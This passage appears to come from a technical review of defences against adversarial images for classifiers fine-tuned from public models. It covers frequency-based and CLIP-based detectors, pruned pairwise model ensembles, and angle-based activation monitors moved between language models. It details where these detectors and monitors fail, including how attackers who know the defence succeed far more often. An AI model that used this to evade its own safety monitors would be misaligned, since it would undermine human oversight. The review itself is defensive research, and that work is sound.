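*Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) tested an image-only detector on more distant datasets. The detector measures how strongly an image matches many wave-like patterns, which differ in fineness and in which part of the image they emphasise. It adds up the results for patterns of similar fineness and passes the totals to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that is the only trained part.

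They trained it on attacks against VGG-16 and tested it on attacks against two other networks. These are its accuracies on equal numbers of clean and adversarial photographs from three collections of faces:

| Faces | Attacks on GoogLeNet | Attacks on CaffeNet |
|---|---|---|
| MEDS | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Multi-PIE | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| PubFig | 99.7% | 99.3% |

This test was fairly easy because it used a universal attack, which adds the same pattern to every image. A repeated pattern is easier to learn than a separate change for each image.

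Detectors lost much more accuracy on new image datasets than on new networks. A detector trained on ImageNet was at least 99.2% accurate on each face dataset, but detectors trained on faces were only 58.8% to 79.9% accurate on ImageNet. The worst, trained on Multi-PIE, caught nearly every adversarial image, but its precision of 54.8% implies that it also flagged about 82% of the clean ones.

Rashidi found the same asymmetry in surveillance video, and these results extend it to adversarial examples. The asymmetry favours students that are more specialised than their teachers. Wang, Qi and colleagues did not reset the threshold on the new images. Doing so might have removed many of the false alarms.

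The detector's false-positive rate was too high for many uses even when the dataset stayed the same. When trained and tested on ImageNet photographs, it flagged about 12% of clean photographs with a one-step attack on VGG-16 and about 20% with a many-step attack.

A large pre-trained network can replace hand-designed patterns. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, to separate clean faces from adversarial ones. They trained a small add-on network and part of the text input, using 1,999 clean images and 1,000 from each of eight attacks. On 106,344 test images, accuracy was at least 99.8% for every attack.

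Its performance fell on some attacks that were missing from the training data. When it was trained on the one-step attack alone, its accuracy on TIPIM, the most distinctive of the eight attacks, was 94.5%. That figure overstates its performance because the test contained unequal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The macro-F1 score, which weights both classes equally, was only 84.4 out of 100.

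This detector depends on CLIP rather than on the protected model. If the developer switches to a newer version of CLIP, the detector becomes a case of transfer learning, with all the problems of a changed backbone. CLIP is also public, so an attacker can study it as they would a public teacher.

### What a detector loses by ignoring the model

A detector that uses only the image cannot tell whether an altered image fools the classifier. Most general attacks on a teacher fail on its students, so the detector may flag images that the student classifies correctly. An operator who wants to know about attempted attacks may not mind, but one who rejects every flagged image will turn away harmless inputs.

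It also loses the amplification inside a network. A change too small to stand out among the pixels can become large in later layers, because the attacker chose it to have that effect. Moitra and colleagues, for example, attribute the AUC of 0.50 against FAB to the attack changing the image too little to affect the energy. By contrast, the density detectors on the medical student models worked almost perfectly against attacks that needed to change each pixel by only one level, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

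Wang, Qi and colleagues say that their method also does not suit attacks that do not look like noise, such as recolouring an object.

However, these detectors might catch images altered to match a target image's activations, because the pixels still contain the alteration. None of the three papers tested this attack, and its alterations may be smoother than the noise these detectors learned from.

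Moitra and colleagues also did not test attacks that try to fool both the detector and the classifier. To defend against such attacks, Wang, Qi and colleagues choose their patterns at random with a secret key, so that an attacker does not know which ones to avoid. Their main argument for this defence is theoretical, and they acknowledge that an attacker with enough queries could still succeed. An attacker who has a copy of an image-only detector can attack it directly, as they could any other neural network.

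### Pruned models and a two-step check

A developer can try to make the attacker's copy of the teacher less useful, rather than look for adversarial images. Wu and colleagues propose leaving the student unchanged and adding a group of two-class models that differ from the teacher.

Each pair of the student's classes has its own model, so 83 people require 83 × 82 / 2 = 3,403 models, and 43 traffic signs require 903. To make a model, the developer starts from the teacher, removes the filters and connections that images of the two classes hardly activate, and trains the rest to distinguish the two classes. The developer repeats the pruning and training several times in the layers that are not frozen.

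The system checks each image in two steps:

1. The student classifies the image, for example as Alice.
2. The system picks five models at random from the 82 that compare Alice with somebody else. If any of them chooses the other person, the system rejects the image.

Most of the five models have usually not been trained on the person who is really in the picture. If Bob alters his photograph to pass as Alice, a model that compares Alice with Carol has not been trained on Bob and can only give one of two wrong answers. If the pruning has removed the resemblance to Alice, that answer may well be Carol. Nearly every model gives the same answer for a real photograph of Alice.

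Each model can therefore be quite weak. The defence lets through about 6.6% of the targeted attacks that fool the unprotected face student. If the five models made independent errors, each would need to catch only about 42% of these attacks, because 0.58⁵ ≈ 0.066. Models pruned from the same teacher probably do not make fully independent errors, so each may need to catch more than 42%.

Wu and colleagues compared this defence with two from Wang and colleagues. The first, input dropout, removes random pixels from the image. The second, neuron distances, retrains the whole student to move its activations away from the teacher's. A targeted attack must make the model predict a particular class, while a non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong prediction.

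| Defence | Faces: accuracy | Faces: targeted attack succeeds | Faces: non-targeted attack succeeds | Signs: accuracy | Signs: targeted attack succeeds | Signs: non-targeted attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 43.5% | 95.2% |
| Input dropout | 49.0% | 4.8% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.9% |
| Neuron distances | 95.1% | 20.6% | 79.0% | 94.0% | 8.4% | 62.7% |
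| Pruned models | 91.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 92.9% | 5.6% | 8.1% |

All three defences work against targeted attacks, but only the pruned models stop most non-targeted ones. Input dropout performs badly on faces partly because it makes the classifier much less accurate. A student that misclassifies half of all clean photographs will also misclassify many attacked ones, even if the attack has no effect.

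The pruned models also helped against the three general attacks made directly on the student, which then succeeded only 1.7% to 6.7% of the time.

### Costs and informed attackers

The protected face system's accuracy on clean photographs is 6.5 percentage points lower than that of the student alone. At 10,000 clean photographs a day, that is about 650 more failures, most of them probably false rejections. Wu and colleagues tried rejecting an image only when two of the models disagreed with the student. Slightly more clean images passed, but so did many more attacks.

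Checking an image took about 2.1 seconds on one processor core, compared with 0.54 seconds for the student alone.

The reported memory overhead is only 3%, because the models share most of the teacher's weights and each needs only a list of what to remove. But this figure seems to include only one list, of 14.25 megabytes. If all 3,403 face models need their own, the lists alone would take up about 48 gigabytes.

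The defence depends heavily on the class list, since adding one person to the 83 requires 83 new two-class models. If only the student's weights change, the two-class models can stay as they are because they come from the teacher.

Secrecy matters even more than cost. Wu and colleagues repeated the attack on the face system with attackers who knew different amounts about the defence:

| What the attacker knows | Targeted attack succeeds | Non-targeted attack succeeds |
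|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| The method, but not how much of each layer to prune | 10.1% | 40.0% |
| Enough to rebuild the same pruned models | 26.2% | 80.1% |

They conclude that the system remains robust even if attackers know the strategy. That may be defensible for targeted attacks, but it is hard to call the system robust when non-targeted attacks succeed 80.1% of the time. Even when only the amounts of pruning are secret, attacks succeed nearly five times as often as they do for an uninformed attacker. This defence therefore also fails by the standard applied to detectors.

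### Students that do not inherit the teacher's weights

The neuron-distance method makes the student differ from the teacher. According to Wang and colleagues, it also hides which teacher a student came from, which makes it harder for an attacker to choose the right public model. But it retrains the whole network, which is difficult when there is little data for the student's task.

This method deliberately causes drift, so a developer who also wants a detector should change the student first and fit the detector afterwards.

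A developer can also start from random weights, which makes the student more robust to these attacks but often much less accurate.

Noisy feature distillation, a training method from 2020, is meant to avoid this trade-off. In feature distillation, a student network learns to produce features like a teacher's without copying the teacher's weights. In the noisy version, the student starts from random weights and classifies clean images about as well as a fine-tuned student. It still benefits from the teacher's knowledge but does not inherit the teacher's exact weaknesses. A detector fitted to the teacher would be of little use on such a student, because the student's units would not be in the same order as the teacher's.

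### Making a monitor portable

Relative representations are meant to let a monitor work on a new model without being retrained. The evidence comes from activation monitors in language models, not from adversarial-example detectors.

Bakker and Louizos run a fixed set of k reference texts, a₁ to aₖ, through each model. They describe a new text x by its angles to these references, rather than by its activations. If g(x) is the list of activations from all layers of the model, the angle to reference aᵢ is

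rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

The monitor receives the k angles. Their number does not depend on the model's width or depth, and the i-th angle always corresponds to the same text. To move the monitor, the developer only has to run the 300 or 600 reference texts through the new model, and needs no labels.

The earlier network with two hidden units shows why this helps. Two inputs had activations (2, 5) and (5, 2), which are 46.4° apart. Swapping the units leaves this angle unchanged, as does any rotation of the activations. Angles do not remove every difference between networks, though. If the first unit's activations become ten times as large, the points move to (20, 5) and (50, 2), and the angle shrinks to 11.7°.

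Bakker and Louizos trained monitors on several models and tested each model with monitors trained on the others. For each new model, they chose the monitor that had worked best on the remaining old models. This choice requires labelled data for those models but not for the new one.

| What the monitor predicts | Ordinary monitor, trained on the model | Angle-based monitor, trained on the model | Angle-based monitor from another model |
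|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to exam questions (MMLU) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe answer (BeaverTails prompts) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answer (Toxic-chat prompts) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a mathematical solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Ordinary monitors did no better than guessing when moved unchanged between models. Using angles reduced accuracy on the original model only slightly. A monitor trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.948 on exam questions when moved to one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a monitor trained on the larger model.

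The method sometimes fails without an obvious reason. For mathematical solutions, monitors trained on other models had an AUC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B. A monitor trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the information was present but the older monitors did not detect it. On TruthfulQA, most of the loss came from one small model that answered the questions badly. Developers cannot reliably predict such failures, so they still need some labelled examples from the new model.

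Losses are larger when false alarms have to be rare. In one test, the models judged whether their own answers were safe, and the monitors predicted those judgements. Moving a monitor to a new model lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.890. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the true-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%. The 76.0% figure applies only if the operator first resets the threshold to give a 10% false-positive rate on the new model.

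The advantage of angle-based monitors after fine-tuning depends on combining several layers. In one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, single-layer angle-based monitors lost an average of 0.130 AUC, compared with 0.081 for ordinary monitors and 0.003 for angle-based monitors that combined six layers.

The approach is promising for image detectors but mostly untested. When Moschella and colleagues moved classifier heads between vision networks, the heads kept about half of their performance, which would be too little for a useful detector. Using angles also would not help against an attack that matches a target image's activations in frozen layers, because two images with the same activations have the same angles to every reference image.
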